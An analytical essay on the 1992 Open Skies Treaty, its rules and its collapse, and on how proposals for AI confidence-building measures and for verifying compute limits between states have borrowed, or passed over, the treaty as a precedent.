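# The Open Skies Treaty as a Model in Proposals for AI Confidence-Building and Verification

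## The Open Skies Treaty and its rules, 1955 to 2021

The Treaty on Open Skies lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph it. Twenty-four states in North America, Europe and the former Soviet Union signed it in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, and it came into force on 1 January 2002. By 2020 its members had flown more than 1,500 missions, most without controversy, as Jones reports in *Making a Better Treaty on Open Skies* (2021). The United States withdrew in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021, which left 32 members, nearly all of them European.

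The Open Skies Treaty is a confidence-building measure (CBM), a step such as notification, observation or information-sharing that lowers the risk of war by mistake. It does not limit weapons. Verification, by contrast, means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping a specific commitment. An Open Skies flight can photograph tanks massing near a border, but it cannot by itself show that a member has broken a commitment about tanks, because the treaty contains none. Members may use the photographs to help check compliance with other agreements, a use the preamble supports.

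States can also monitor each other through national technical means and on-site inspections. National technical means are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, which it uses to check compliance with an agreement without entering the other side's territory. In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit a facility under agreed rules. Overflight falls somewhere between the two, because the host consents and puts its own people on the aircraft, but inspectors don't enter any buildings. This difference matters for AI because some writers who cite the treaty want to observe compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems, which comes mostly from specialized chips in data centers. They measure the size of a training run in total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer.

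### From Eisenhower's offer to a treaty

President Dwight Eisenhower made the original offer at a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955. In *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, Eisenhower (1955) proposed to the Soviet delegates that the two countries give each other a complete blueprint of their military establishments. Each would then provide the other with facilities for aerial photography and let it take any pictures it chose and carry them home. Earlier in the speech, Eisenhower conceded that American scientists knew of no inspection method that could ensure nuclear weapons had been eliminated. The offer therefore had a more modest aim than proving disarmament, which was to use aerial photography to warn of a surprise attack.

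The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev refused. The Office of the Historian's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960*, a US State Department history, describes the refusal as continuing the Soviet policy of rejecting any form of international inspection. The bargain was also arguably lopsided, because a closed society gives up more secrecy than an open one when both agree to be photographed. The United States then photographed the Soviet Union without permission, flying U-2 spy planes over it from July 1956 until a Soviet missile brought one down on 1 May 1960. Eisenhower defended the flights as necessary in the absence of an open skies agreement. Satellites soon replaced the flights.

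George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Revives Ike's 'Open Skies' Proposal* reported that he wanted the flights to complement satellites and the other members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact to join. *Open Skies Treaty* (Bell and Wier, 2019) describes the proposal as a test of whether the Soviet government's new openness was real. The Soviet government resisted again, but a new Russian government agreed in 1992 to open all of its territory.

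According to Jones, the United States and its allies at first wanted to use any sensor and look at anything, while the Soviet delegation wanted primitive sensors, a narrow definition of the flights' purpose, and some areas off-limits. The Americans prevailed on territory. The Czech ambassador proposed a compromise on sensors, which was to permit any that all members could buy commercially. The negotiators then decided that the sensors should be able to tell a tank from a truck in any weather, day or night, and worked out from that how sharp the images needed to be.

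The treaty entered into force ten years after it was signed. It first needed twenty ratifications, including those of every signatory with a yearly quota of eight or more flights, so any one of these larger members could delay it for all the others. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *Treaty on Open Skies*, dates the deposit that met this requirement to 2 November 2001.

### One flight, step by step

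Six features of the treaty's design matter to anyone who wants to copy it: reciprocity, access to the whole territory, short notice, sensors with a performance cap that other members can certify, data open to every member, and a standing commission that decides by consensus. The treaty sets out the rules for these in nineteen articles and twelve annexes. The Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) contains the articles and the quotas, and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Open Skies Treaty* contains the annexes on certification, inspection and film.

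The treaty gives each state two yearly quotas. The passive quota is the number of flights a state must accept, and the active quota is the number it may carry out, which cannot exceed its passive quota. The United States took a passive quota of 42, as did Russia and Belarus, which joined as a single group. Germany, France and the United Kingdom took 12 each, and Portugal took two. Each state has the right to fly over another as many times as that state may fly over it, though in practice states chose where to use their flights. The first distribution gave the United States eight flights over Russia and Belarus, and gave them four over the United States. By early 2019, according to Bell and Wier, the United States had flown over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia had flown over the United States.

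The observing state must notify the host at least 72 hours before its team arrives, and must tell every other member at the same time. This notice names the people, the aircraft, the airfield and the approximate distance, but not the route. The team submits its route only after it has reached the airfield, and takes off at least 24 hours after submitting it. The host therefore has three days' warning of the visit but perhaps only one day's warning of the route, which is why Bell and Wier can write of 24 hours' notice although the treaty requires 72. The whole visit, from the team's scheduled arrival to the end of the flight, may last no more than 96 hours.

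The host may insist on supplying the aircraft. Otherwise the visitors bring their own, of a type that members have already certified. The Government of Canada text permits four kinds of sensor and caps each by ground resolution, the smallest distance at which two neighbouring objects still show up as separate:

| Sensor | Sharpest resolution permitted |
|---|---|
| Optical cameras | 30 cm |
| Video cameras | 30 cm |
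| Infrared line scanners | 50 cm |
| Sideways-looking radar | 3 m |

Certification turns these caps into height limits that a crew can follow. Experts from the member states, normally no more than 40 and no more than four from any one state, examine the aircraft on the ground for up to three eight-hour periods. The aircraft then flies over a target of black and white bars, and the experts find the lowest height at which the camera's resolution is no finer than 30 cm. The camera may not be used below that height on any later flight. If the experts cannot agree on their report, the aircraft cannot be used until they do.

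Certification covers a type of aircraft, so the host still needs to check the individual aircraft that arrives. The annexes in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies copy allow the host up to ten inspectors and eight hours, along with X-ray and ultrasonic equipment and a video probe for looking into cavities. The inspectors confirm that the sensors match the certified set and that the aircraft carries no other collection equipment, since the treaty forbids collecting any other electronic signals. They may also demand a demonstration flight of up to two hours.

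The route may cover any point on the host's territory, including airspace that the host has marked as hazardous. The aircraft must stay at least ten kilometres from the border of a neighbouring state that is not a member, may not circle a single point, and may not exceed a maximum distance that depends on the airfield (5,000 kilometres from Kubinka, near Moscow, and 945 from the airfield in Belgium). The host has four hours to accept the plan or propose changes. It may propose changes only if weather affects safety, an airfield is out of service, or the plan breaks the route rules, and no change may put any point of the territory off limits. If the two sides have not agreed within eight hours, the visitors may cancel the flight without losing any of their quota.

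Refusing a flight outright is harder. The host may prohibit a flight that does not comply with the treaty, for instance because the team arrived more than 24 hours late or the aircraft failed inspection, but national security is not a permitted ground. The host must explain any prohibition in writing to all members within seven days.

Host personnel ride along, normally two flight monitors and an interpreter, plus one monitor for each sensor station. They may visit the flight deck, listen to the radio and watch the sensors operate. When the host supplies the aircraft, the visitors ride along and have the right to direct the sensors.

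The pictures stay on board until the flight ends, and nobody may transmit them from the air. Both sides watch as the crew seals the film. The state that develops it must let up to two officials from the other state observe, and must finish within three days if the host arranged the laboratory or ten if the observer did. The host is entitled to a copy, and any other member can request one. Jones regards this access as the main benefit for small states, which fly little and have no satellites. Article IX restricts use of the data to "the attainment of the purposes of this Treaty". Jones writes that members may use the data for any purpose, which is broader than the text allows, although the preamble describes the treaty's purposes so broadly that the difference may be small.

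The Open Skies Consultative Commission, in Vienna, handles questions the rules leave open. It reviews the distribution of quotas each year, takes up complaints about compliance, and can approve new or better sensors without a treaty amendment, so members don't have to ratify the change. Members began to move from film to digital cameras this way in 2010. The commission decides by consensus, defined as the absence of any objection, so one member can block a decision.

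### Kaliningrad, Georgia and the lost season of 2018

Kaliningrad is a small Russian territory on the Baltic, cut off from the rest of the country. In 2014 a Polish observation flight went back and forth across it in long parallel strips and disrupted civilian air traffic. Russia responded by limiting flights over Kaliningrad to 500 kilometres. Bell and Wier find no basis for this limit in the treaty, which sets maximum distances by airfield, not by region, and gives observation flights priority over regular traffic. The United States restricted Russian flights over Hawaii and Alaska in return. The dispute may have been easing by February 2020, when Russia let a joint Estonian, Lithuanian and American flight cover about 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad.

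The Georgian dispute was about the ten-kilometre rule. Russia recognizes Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions that broke away from Georgia, as independent states. Because neither belongs to the treaty, Russia kept observation flights ten kilometres back from its borders with them. Most of the world regards those borders as borders with Georgia, a treaty member, so Russia was using a flight rule to press a territorial claim. It tried something similar in Crimea, which it had annexed from Ukraine, by naming an airfield there as a refuelling site, so that any crew that landed would seem to accept Russian sovereignty.

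Georgia retaliated by suspending the treaty toward Russia, a step the treaty does not allow. For some years the members worked around this by giving Russia no flights over Georgia in the yearly distribution. The workaround failed for 2018, Georgia withheld its consent to the entire distribution, and regular flights stopped for a year. Under the treaty, the previous year's quotas carry over for any state whose share remains in dispute, but this provision did not prevent the stoppage. Only special flights outside the quotas remained possible, and in December 2018 the United States and Ukraine used the treaty to gather imagery after a Russian attack on Ukrainian ships.

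### The two withdrawals

The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 22 May 2020 and left the treaty on 22 November. The State Department cited repeated Russian violations, which the defence publisher Janes reported included the closed corridor along the Georgian border. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also said Russia was turning the treaty into a weapon by using its flights to target critical infrastructure in the United States. American critics had long argued that satellites made the flights unnecessary.

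Jones treats these reasons as a pretext for an administration that disliked multilateral agreements, and says that official American complaints became accusations of cheating only under President Donald Trump. But Bell and Wier, who also defend the treaty, date the American finding that Russia was failing to meet its obligations to 2016, before Trump took office. Jones's argument is stronger on infrastructure. The United States had itself insisted on the right to photograph everything, so the charge is weak as an allegation of a breach. It makes more sense as an objection to the treaty's terms by a later government that no longer wanted to accept this exposure in return for the access its predecessors had demanded.

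Russia at first said it would stay if the remaining members promised to keep their pictures of Russia from Washington and to let Russian flights still cover American bases in Europe. The treaty already dealt with both points, and the allies were reluctant to set a precedent for extra assurances. On 15 January 2021 Russia announced that it was starting to withdraw, complaining that the American exit had upset the balance of interests among the members. In May the Biden administration decided not to rejoin, and Russia left that December. According to The Fulcrum, a US news outlet, the treaty then lost most of its strategic value because its main purpose had been to let those two countries observe each other.

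The 32 remaining states include Canada, Turkey, Ukraine, Georgia, the United Kingdom and most of the European Union, along with Belarus, which used to share a quota with Russia. *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, a page from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), describes a commission that still meets every month and reviews the flight quotas every year. The treaty is therefore still in force in 2026. It is less clear how many flights take place, because the OSCE gives no count of flights since Russia left.

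## Open Skies in proposals on military AI, 2020 to 2026

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre mention the Open Skies Treaty once in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report on confidence-building measures for military AI that later writers on the subject have drawn on. It was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. Scharre works at CNAS and led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In a background section on whether military AI threatens international stability, they write that the United States and the Soviet Union at times "cooperated to avoid miscalculation and improve stability". Their two examples are the Open Skies Treaty and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated how the two navies behaved around each other.

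Open Skies doesn't quite fit that sentence. States signed it in March 1992, three months after the Soviet Union dissolved, and Washington's partner was a new Russian government. The error matters a little for the argument. Open Skies is weaker evidence than Incidents at Sea about what the United States and China might accept in the 2020s, because former enemies agreed to it during an unusual thaw, while two hostile superpowers agreed to Incidents at Sea in the middle of the Cold War.

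### Three uses of a precedent

A writer can cite an old treaty simply as proof that rivals can cooperate, in which case its contents hardly matter. A writer can also cite it as an example of a type of measure, such as observation, but the treaty must then belong to that type. The most demanding use is to borrow a specific rule, such as a notice period, a quota or a limit on sensors, and explain how it would work for the new technology.

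Horowitz and Scharre cite Open Skies only as proof of cooperation and never describe a flight. Their history of CBMs omits the treaty, although it is one of the purest examples of a CBM. The history starts with the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to in June 1963, followed by the Incidents at Sea agreement, which took five years to negotiate, and the 1975 Helsinki conference, where states formalized the concept. It also covers later arrangements between India and China, between India and Pakistan, and in Southeast Asia.

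In the abstract of *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney recommend drawing on Cold War confidence-building measures, but warn that such measures probably won't succeed today unless states adapt them to current conditions. The abstract does not mention Open Skies or any other treaty.

Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS report lists four kinds of confidence-building measures, taken from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins. One kind, inspections and observers, would include Open Skies. The report then discusses thirteen measures for military AI, none of which would involve sending inspectors or observers. It groups the measures by the problem each one addresses, so the sorting below into Desjardins's four kinds is approximate.

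| Kind of CBM | Measures for military AI in the CNAS report |
|---|---|
| Information-sharing and communication | Dialogues between academics; dialogues between militaries; public statements on the importance of testing; publication of testing procedures; joint civilian research on AI safety; visible or electronic markings on autonomous systems |
| Inspections and observers | None |
| Rules of the road | Norms for responsible use; a code of conduct; common testing standards; an "international autonomous incidents agreement" |
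| Limits on readiness and operations | Areas off limits to autonomous systems; human control over nuclear launch decisions; no nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or submarines |

Horowitz and Scharre do not argue at length against inspections. They come closest to giving a reason when they discuss testing, where they suggest that states publish how they test military AI without revealing the technical capabilities of particular systems. They model this on the US military's approach to legal reviews of new weapons, which is to encourage other states to carry out reviews without sharing its own. Because the proposal would extend an existing American practice, they expect the United States to support it more readily than "more intrusive measures".

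That is a judgement about what the US government will tolerate, and it is probably right. It does not address how much a rival would learn. A state that publishes its testing procedures decides what to describe, whereas an Open Skies crew chooses which places to photograph. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that nobody could enforce or verify common testing standards. They worry more that the measure might succeed, because an adversary that learned to test its systems properly would have more effective weapons.

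### Why Incidents at Sea was easier to borrow

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment by the US and Soviet navies, gave them ways to communicate about submarines and ship movements, and had them consult regularly. Horowitz and Scharre propose a similar agreement for autonomous aircraft and vessels, with rules for how they behave near other countries' forces. States could also tell one another about deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries would have a channel for questions, perhaps including a hotline for use during incidents. The agreement would not have to be legally binding.

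This borrowing works because other navies can see whether a drone keeps its distance and whether it fires first, so they can check a rule about its conduct. They could not check a rule about its programming, because watching a drone does not reveal its code or how much it decides for itself. Warships and privateers in the age of sail raised a similar problem, since their captains operated largely on their own once at sea. Horowitz and Scharre therefore also cite maritime prize law, the rules on which ships a captain could attack and what cargo he could seize.

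Aerial photography also does poorly by the same standard. A camera that can tell a tank from a truck could provide a useful count of the drones parked at an airfield, but an autonomous drone and a remotely piloted one can look identical from above. This limitation follows from what Horowitz and Scharre write about code, though they do not give it as their reason for leaving Open Skies aside.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement also has supporters in China, which never belonged to Open Skies. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, published an article calling for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, and used the agreement as his example.

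The record of such agreements is mixed. The United States and China signed maritime safety agreements in 1998 and 2014, but their ships and aircraft continued to have dangerous encounters. Horowitz and Scharre also cite the rule that submarines had to surface before attacking merchant ships, which collapsed in the First World War because surfacing exposed them to attack. Rules for autonomous vessels could also collapse if obeying them became a serious disadvantage in combat.

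### CBMs as something to do before verification

CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021) is the transcript of a panel that Scharre chaired that March. Nobody on the panel mentioned Open Skies. Horowitz again suggested an agreement in the style of Incidents at Sea. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recalled a different Cold War example, in which the United States gave the Soviet Union its technology for preventing unauthorized use of nuclear weapons because both sides were safer if both had it.

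An audience member asked how to verify that a state was keeping AI out of its nuclear decisions. Horowitz thought this would be "extremely tricky". Toner described research on software that could confirm one fact about a system without exposing the rest, much as a sniffer dog lets border agents check a suitcase without opening it. Kerstin Vignard, of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), replied that states would wait years if they insisted on verification first, and that they could adopt CBMs in the meantime.

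Vignard's answer may explain why this literature makes so little use of Open Skies. These writers turned to CBMs because they wanted steps that states could take soon and cheaply. Open Skies is a CBM in purpose, but its procedures are as slow and elaborate as those of a verification treaty.

Even writers who want binding limits do not draw on the Open Skies Treaty. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lamberth and Scharre considered how states could verify an agreement restricting military AI. Inspectors could examine a weapon's software, as nuclear inspectors examine civilian facilities, but the state "could simply update its software after inspectors leave", which takes far less time than building another missile. Devices installed on the weapon could report any change, or the weapon's makers could fix the approved code permanently in hardware. However, a routine update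 on the eve of a conflict might trigger a monitoring device's alarm, and other states might mistake the update for cheating. Lamberth and Scharre consider inspections a weak option until someone solves the update problem.

They suggest three alternatives that avoid looking at code:

- **Restrict physical characteristics.** States could ban all small armed drones, since nobody could reliably tell the smart ones from the dumb ones. Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile for a similar reason, because it was hard to verify which ones carried nuclear warheads.
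- **Regulate conduct.** This is the logic of the autonomous incidents agreement, and it has the same weakness as inspection, because an update can change a vessel's behaviour overnight. It also fails for uses that nobody outside can observe, such as AI in nuclear command.
- **Restrict computing hardware.** States could control access to the specialized chips that advanced AI needs. Their example is the set of export controls that the United States imposed on China in October 2022.

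Observation flights would suit the first of these best, because photographs show the size and number of weapons. But as an example of how states have monitored arms limits from a distance, Lamberth and Scharre cite national intelligence collection, which the two superpowers relied on for the nuclear arms treaties of the 1970s. They also mention the Outer Space Treaty, which provides for states to view one another's launches. They were therefore interested in observation but did not use Open Skies as an example.

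### Open Skies as an example of verification

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) also mentions the treaty by name. The paper is the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley organized for AI companies, officials and academics. It covers foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Under the heading of observation and verification, it lists three arms control treaties with third-party checks, then adds Open Skies as an agreement outside the United Nations in which verification is "a key feature". It explains in one sentence that members may fly observation aircraft to collect data on some military capabilities and activities.

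Open Skies serves here as an example of a type of measure, but not a very good one, because the treaty sets no weapons limits of its own for the flights to verify. The rest of the list is also imprecise. It includes the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification regime, as Horowitz had pointed out at the CNAS panel. The sentence on Open Skies is in the present tense and doesn't mention that the United States and Russia had both left the treaty by the time the proceedings came out in August 2023.

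The proposals by Horowitz and Scharre and by Shoker and colleagues do not depend on the Open Skies example and take no rules from the treaty. After mentioning it, Shoker and colleagues turn directly to export controls on chips, which they doubt will be enough to prevent misuse. They recommend crisis hotlines, incident reports, published documentation of what a model can do, labels for AI-generated content, joint exercises, and shared datasets and safety tests. They expect some countries to think that CBMs put them at a disadvantage, which could make more intrusive monitoring "politically intractable in the near-term".

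A year later, four of the workshop's participants came closer to proposing observation, without mentioning Open Skies. Their paper, *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024), took as its precedent the missile-launch notifications that Russia kept sending to the United States after invading Ukraine. This was a sensible precedent in 2024, because the two countries were still exchanging notifications after both had withdrawn from Open Skies. By analogy, the paper proposes that governments share the results of safety tests and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm.

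They add that two or more states could hold joint red-teaming exercises and "directly observe the model's behavior in a controlled setting". Of the ideas in these texts, this is the closest to inviting a foreign observer. They compare the exercises to diplomatic war games. The visitors would have much less freedom than an Open Skies crew, since the host could decide which model to show them.

### The precedent in 2026

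Horowitz (2026) returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, after two years as a Pentagon official. He repeats Desjardins's four kinds of CBM, including inspections and observers, and again proposes an autonomous incidents agreement without naming Open Skies. In 2021 the idea appealed because other countries could watch how a machine behaved, but the later version puts more weight on states telling one another about their autonomous systems, so that an accident is less likely to look like an attack. This requires more trust, because a rival would have to believe a government that blamed its software. Horowitz is also less enthusiastic about the original Incidents at Sea agreement, writing that it reduced the risk of accidental conflict "albeit mildly".

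By then he had precedents that concerned AI itself. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, and sixty countries had endorsed an American declaration on responsible military use of AI. Writers no longer need to cite the 1992 Open Skies Treaty to show that rivals can agree.

UNIDIR published a framing paper on CBMs for AI in 2022, which Shoker and colleagues cite when discussing why CBMs suit a general-purpose technology. Apart from that paper, the work comes from a small group of people. Horowitz or Scharre contributed to five of the seven texts considered here, and Shoker and Reddie led the other two. The preference for Incidents at Sea therefore reflects the judgement of a few people who know one another's work, and is weaker evidence against Open Skies than seven independent judgements would be.

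## Open Skies in proposals to verify limits on AI development, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, a growing group of writers shifted their attention from how drones behave to what AI models other countries are training. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which sit in large buildings and use a great deal of power. A foreign government may be able to find such a site and learn something about its use, but it is unlikely to be able to read the code on a warship. Lamberth and Scharre had already suggested controlling access to the chips. Several of the newer proposals go further and restrict large training runs themselves. Such restrictions need verification, which changed which older treaties were worth citing.

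### The nuclear treaties as the model

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied three groups of agreements: the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, the American-Soviet and later American-Russian limits on missiles and bombers, and the bans on nuclear testing. The study does not mention Open Skies by name. A footnote may explain this, as it lists only two major non-nuclear security agreements since the Second World War with verification requirements, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. Open Skies would not belong on such a list because it limits no weapons.

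Baker drew a warning from the record of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency at first concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and it missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. After the Gulf War of 1991 revealed how close Iraq had come to a bomb, many states gave the agency wider access. Verifying an AI agreement would likewise require checking the chips in known data centers and finding undeclared ones.

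For the known sites, Baker describes a system of accounts. Each state reports the location and serial number of its advanced chips. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random, ask the operator to produce those chips, and check that nobody has tampered with them. The number of chips to examine each year is

n = F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

where N is the total number of chips, M is the number that a serious violation would require, p is the desired chance of catching the violation, and F is how often per year inspectors must repeat the check. Suppose the world had 2.5 billion such chips and a cheat needed 100,000 of them for a year. A 90 per cent chance of detection would then require inspectors to examine about 58,000 chips. If 10,000 chips were enough to cheat, the figure would rise to about 580,000. Baker's rough estimate is that inspections on this scale would cost about as much, relative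 to the world economy, as states already accept for nuclear inspections, or less.

To detect undeclared sites, Baker proposes satellites, monitoring of equipment purchases, and challenge inspections, which one party requests because it suspects a violation. Detecting these sites is the task closest to what an Open Skies aircraft does, and Baker relies on national technical means for it.

Baker takes several other parts of the scheme from nuclear practice, some of it older than the Open Skies Treaty, so their resemblance to Open Skies isn't evidence of borrowing. Inspectors arrive at short notice, hosts escort them and examine their equipment, and the American-Russian treaties set yearly quotas of 10 to 28 inspections.

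Baker acknowledges that the nuclear comparison also has gaps. Enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can pick up on a cloth, but a training run leaves no equivalent trace. Nuclear inspectors also never had to establish what software a machine was running. Baker's optimism therefore depends on new methods for checking what a chip is doing without exposing its owner's secrets.

### What the later proposals borrow

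The precedents changed little over the next two years. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites Baker's study and several IAEA publications. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests that a two-country AI agreement could copy provisions from the START treaties, which cut American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It also warns that deciding by consensus can cause gridlock. Its example is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, though the lost Open Skies season of 2018 would also have been a good one.

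*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) models its framework partly on financial audits and partly on the IAEA, which checks whether a state's declarations are correct and complete. Its review of past arms control includes the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, a closely related agreement to Open Skies that also dates from the end of the Cold War.

These writers differ on how much to expect from technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible and argued that physical inspections of data centers could often replace them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions but still concludes that states could verify rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of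 its schemes would install purpose-built verification hardware in the data centers. Either approach would put people or devices inside buildings that Open Skies crews had no right to enter.

The most complete plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would also apply to organizations far smaller than the largest companies.

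Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using supply-chain records, data on power consumption, reports from whistleblowers, and challenge inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, because the authors doubt that anyone can yet verify a chip's use from a distance.

The main text of the proposal does not mention Open Skies, and its methods have precedents in other treaties. "Challenge inspection" is a term from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft also protects each government's own intelligence gathering, an idea that dates from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which relied solely on such "national technical means" for verification.

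Open Skies would fit better at the start of the plan. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for a treaty limiting AI development, and recommend starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. At that stage, states could agree to observe one another's data centers without first agreeing on a FLOP limit.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, ask how governments could turn broad safety goals into concrete claims that another country can check. They describe three complementary ways of checking, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. This problem did not arise under Open Skies because the treaty set no limits of its own to check.

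### Warning without a cap

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement whose aim is similar to that of Eisenhower's 1955 offer, which was meant to give warning of an attack. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. Both could still develop AI as fast as they liked, but neither could carry out a large run in secret. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

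The bargain appeals only to governments that expect the race to stay close. Daley admits that a country has no reason to warn its rival if it thinks a short lead could become permanent.

Daley does not cite Open Skies, despite the common purpose. The main example is the test-ban negotiation of early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and were not derived from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which would have required inspectors.

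Daley expects a vicious circle in AI monitoring. A government that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use the doubt to demand more intrusive checks, and the fear of espionage grows. Better analysis makes the problem worse in one respect, because a monitor with good AI tools could infer a laboratory's schedule or a country's compute reserves from harmless-looking records.

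The proposed remedy is "filterability", meaning that the inspected side should be able to confirm what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Open Skies provided a crude version of this by certifying cameras and sharing film, but Pompeo still complained about targeting.

Other writers use language that sounds like Open Skies but mean something else. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, calls trust between Washington and Beijing unrealistic but "mutual visibility" achievable. Thorbecke uses "visibility" to mean that each government should know what the other fears from AI and what it is doing about it, which they could learn through official talks and informal meetings of experts. The column does not propose observing data centers or mention the treaty. No well-known essay from 2026 seems to propose an Open Skies arrangement for AI by name.

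Governments have so far agreed only to talk. According to the American account of their September 2026 meeting, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classifies both as confidence-building measures because they restrain neither country and include no verification. They resemble the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow more than the observation flights of Open Skies.

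### A score for Open Skies

One study does draw on Open Skies by name for lessons about AI. In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, at Uppsala University, brought together about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students for two days of work with its database of treaties. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, used it to ask whether states design stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. They scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six variables:

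- **Mechanism count** (weight 2.0): how many ways the agreement provides to check compliance.
- **Access depth** (2.0): how far inspectors may go.
- **Trigger automaticity** (1.5): whether inspections happen automatically, or the other side can delay or reject them.
- **Phase coverage** (1.5): how many stages of a weapon's life the checks reach.
- **Inspector independence**: whether a third party inspects, or the members inspect each other.
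- **National technical means**: whether the agreement provides for them.

The article does not state the last two weights, but says they are lower than the others because these variables are part of the institutional setting and don't directly verify anything. The scores it reports are:

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 53.74 |
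| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Open Skies scores above the average for agreements on high-risk weapons, which is 13.97 points higher than the average for those on low-risk weapons. Wan and colleagues attribute the result to automatic triggers and deep access. This explanation fits the treaty's rules on quotas, refusals and territory.

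They conclude that the politics of a negotiation explain such outliers better than the danger of the weapons does. They attribute the highest scores to "political symmetry", when two rivals have an equal incentive and ability to demand inspections. The Iran deal, which ranks fourth, does not fit this account because it was lopsided. Baker groups it with agreements in which a state under suspicion accepts inspections in return for economic or security benefits.

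The weights probably favour Open Skies. The four published weights add up to 7, and each of the other two must be below 1.5, so in a simple weighted average the first four variables would determine more than 70 per cent of the score. Open Skies is likely to do badly on the remaining two, because its members do their own observing and it is not a treaty about satellites. Readers who care more about neutral inspectors can change the weights in the article's interactive tool, which would presumably lower the Open Skies score. START I would probably still score higher, since its parties also inspected each other and it did protect national technical means, so the ranking of the two treaties is more reliable than the 22-point gap between them.

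The results depend on how each treaty is scored as well as on the weights. The Antarctic Treaty gives members' observers access to every station at any time and allows aerial observation of the whole continent, yet it scores less than half as much as Open Skies. Two days is a short time to settle such scoring choices, and two decimal places suggest more precision than the method can deliver. The score is also based on written rules, so it doesn't reflect the lost season or the two withdrawals.

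Wan and colleagues infer that heavier oversight of more capable AI systems has some precedent, but that states will find it easiest to add less intrusive checks. Developers of the most advanced models could face reporting duties and reviews that begin automatically under set conditions. Deep access to systems or training data would be much harder to arrange and justify. Open Skies fits this conclusion awkwardly, because deep access is half the reason for its high score. Wan and colleagues use the treaty to show that a strong political push can produce more verification than one would expect from the danger alone, and they don't adapt any of its flight rules to AI.

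### Who does the inspecting

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a second article from the Uppsala event, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, does not mention Open Skies but helps to compare it with other treaties. It examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Inspectors can come from the parties themselves, from an organization that the treaty creates, or from an existing organization. Two-country treaties use inspectors from the parties 95 per cent of the time. Under the INF Treaty, for example, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Multilateral treaties use institutional inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time.

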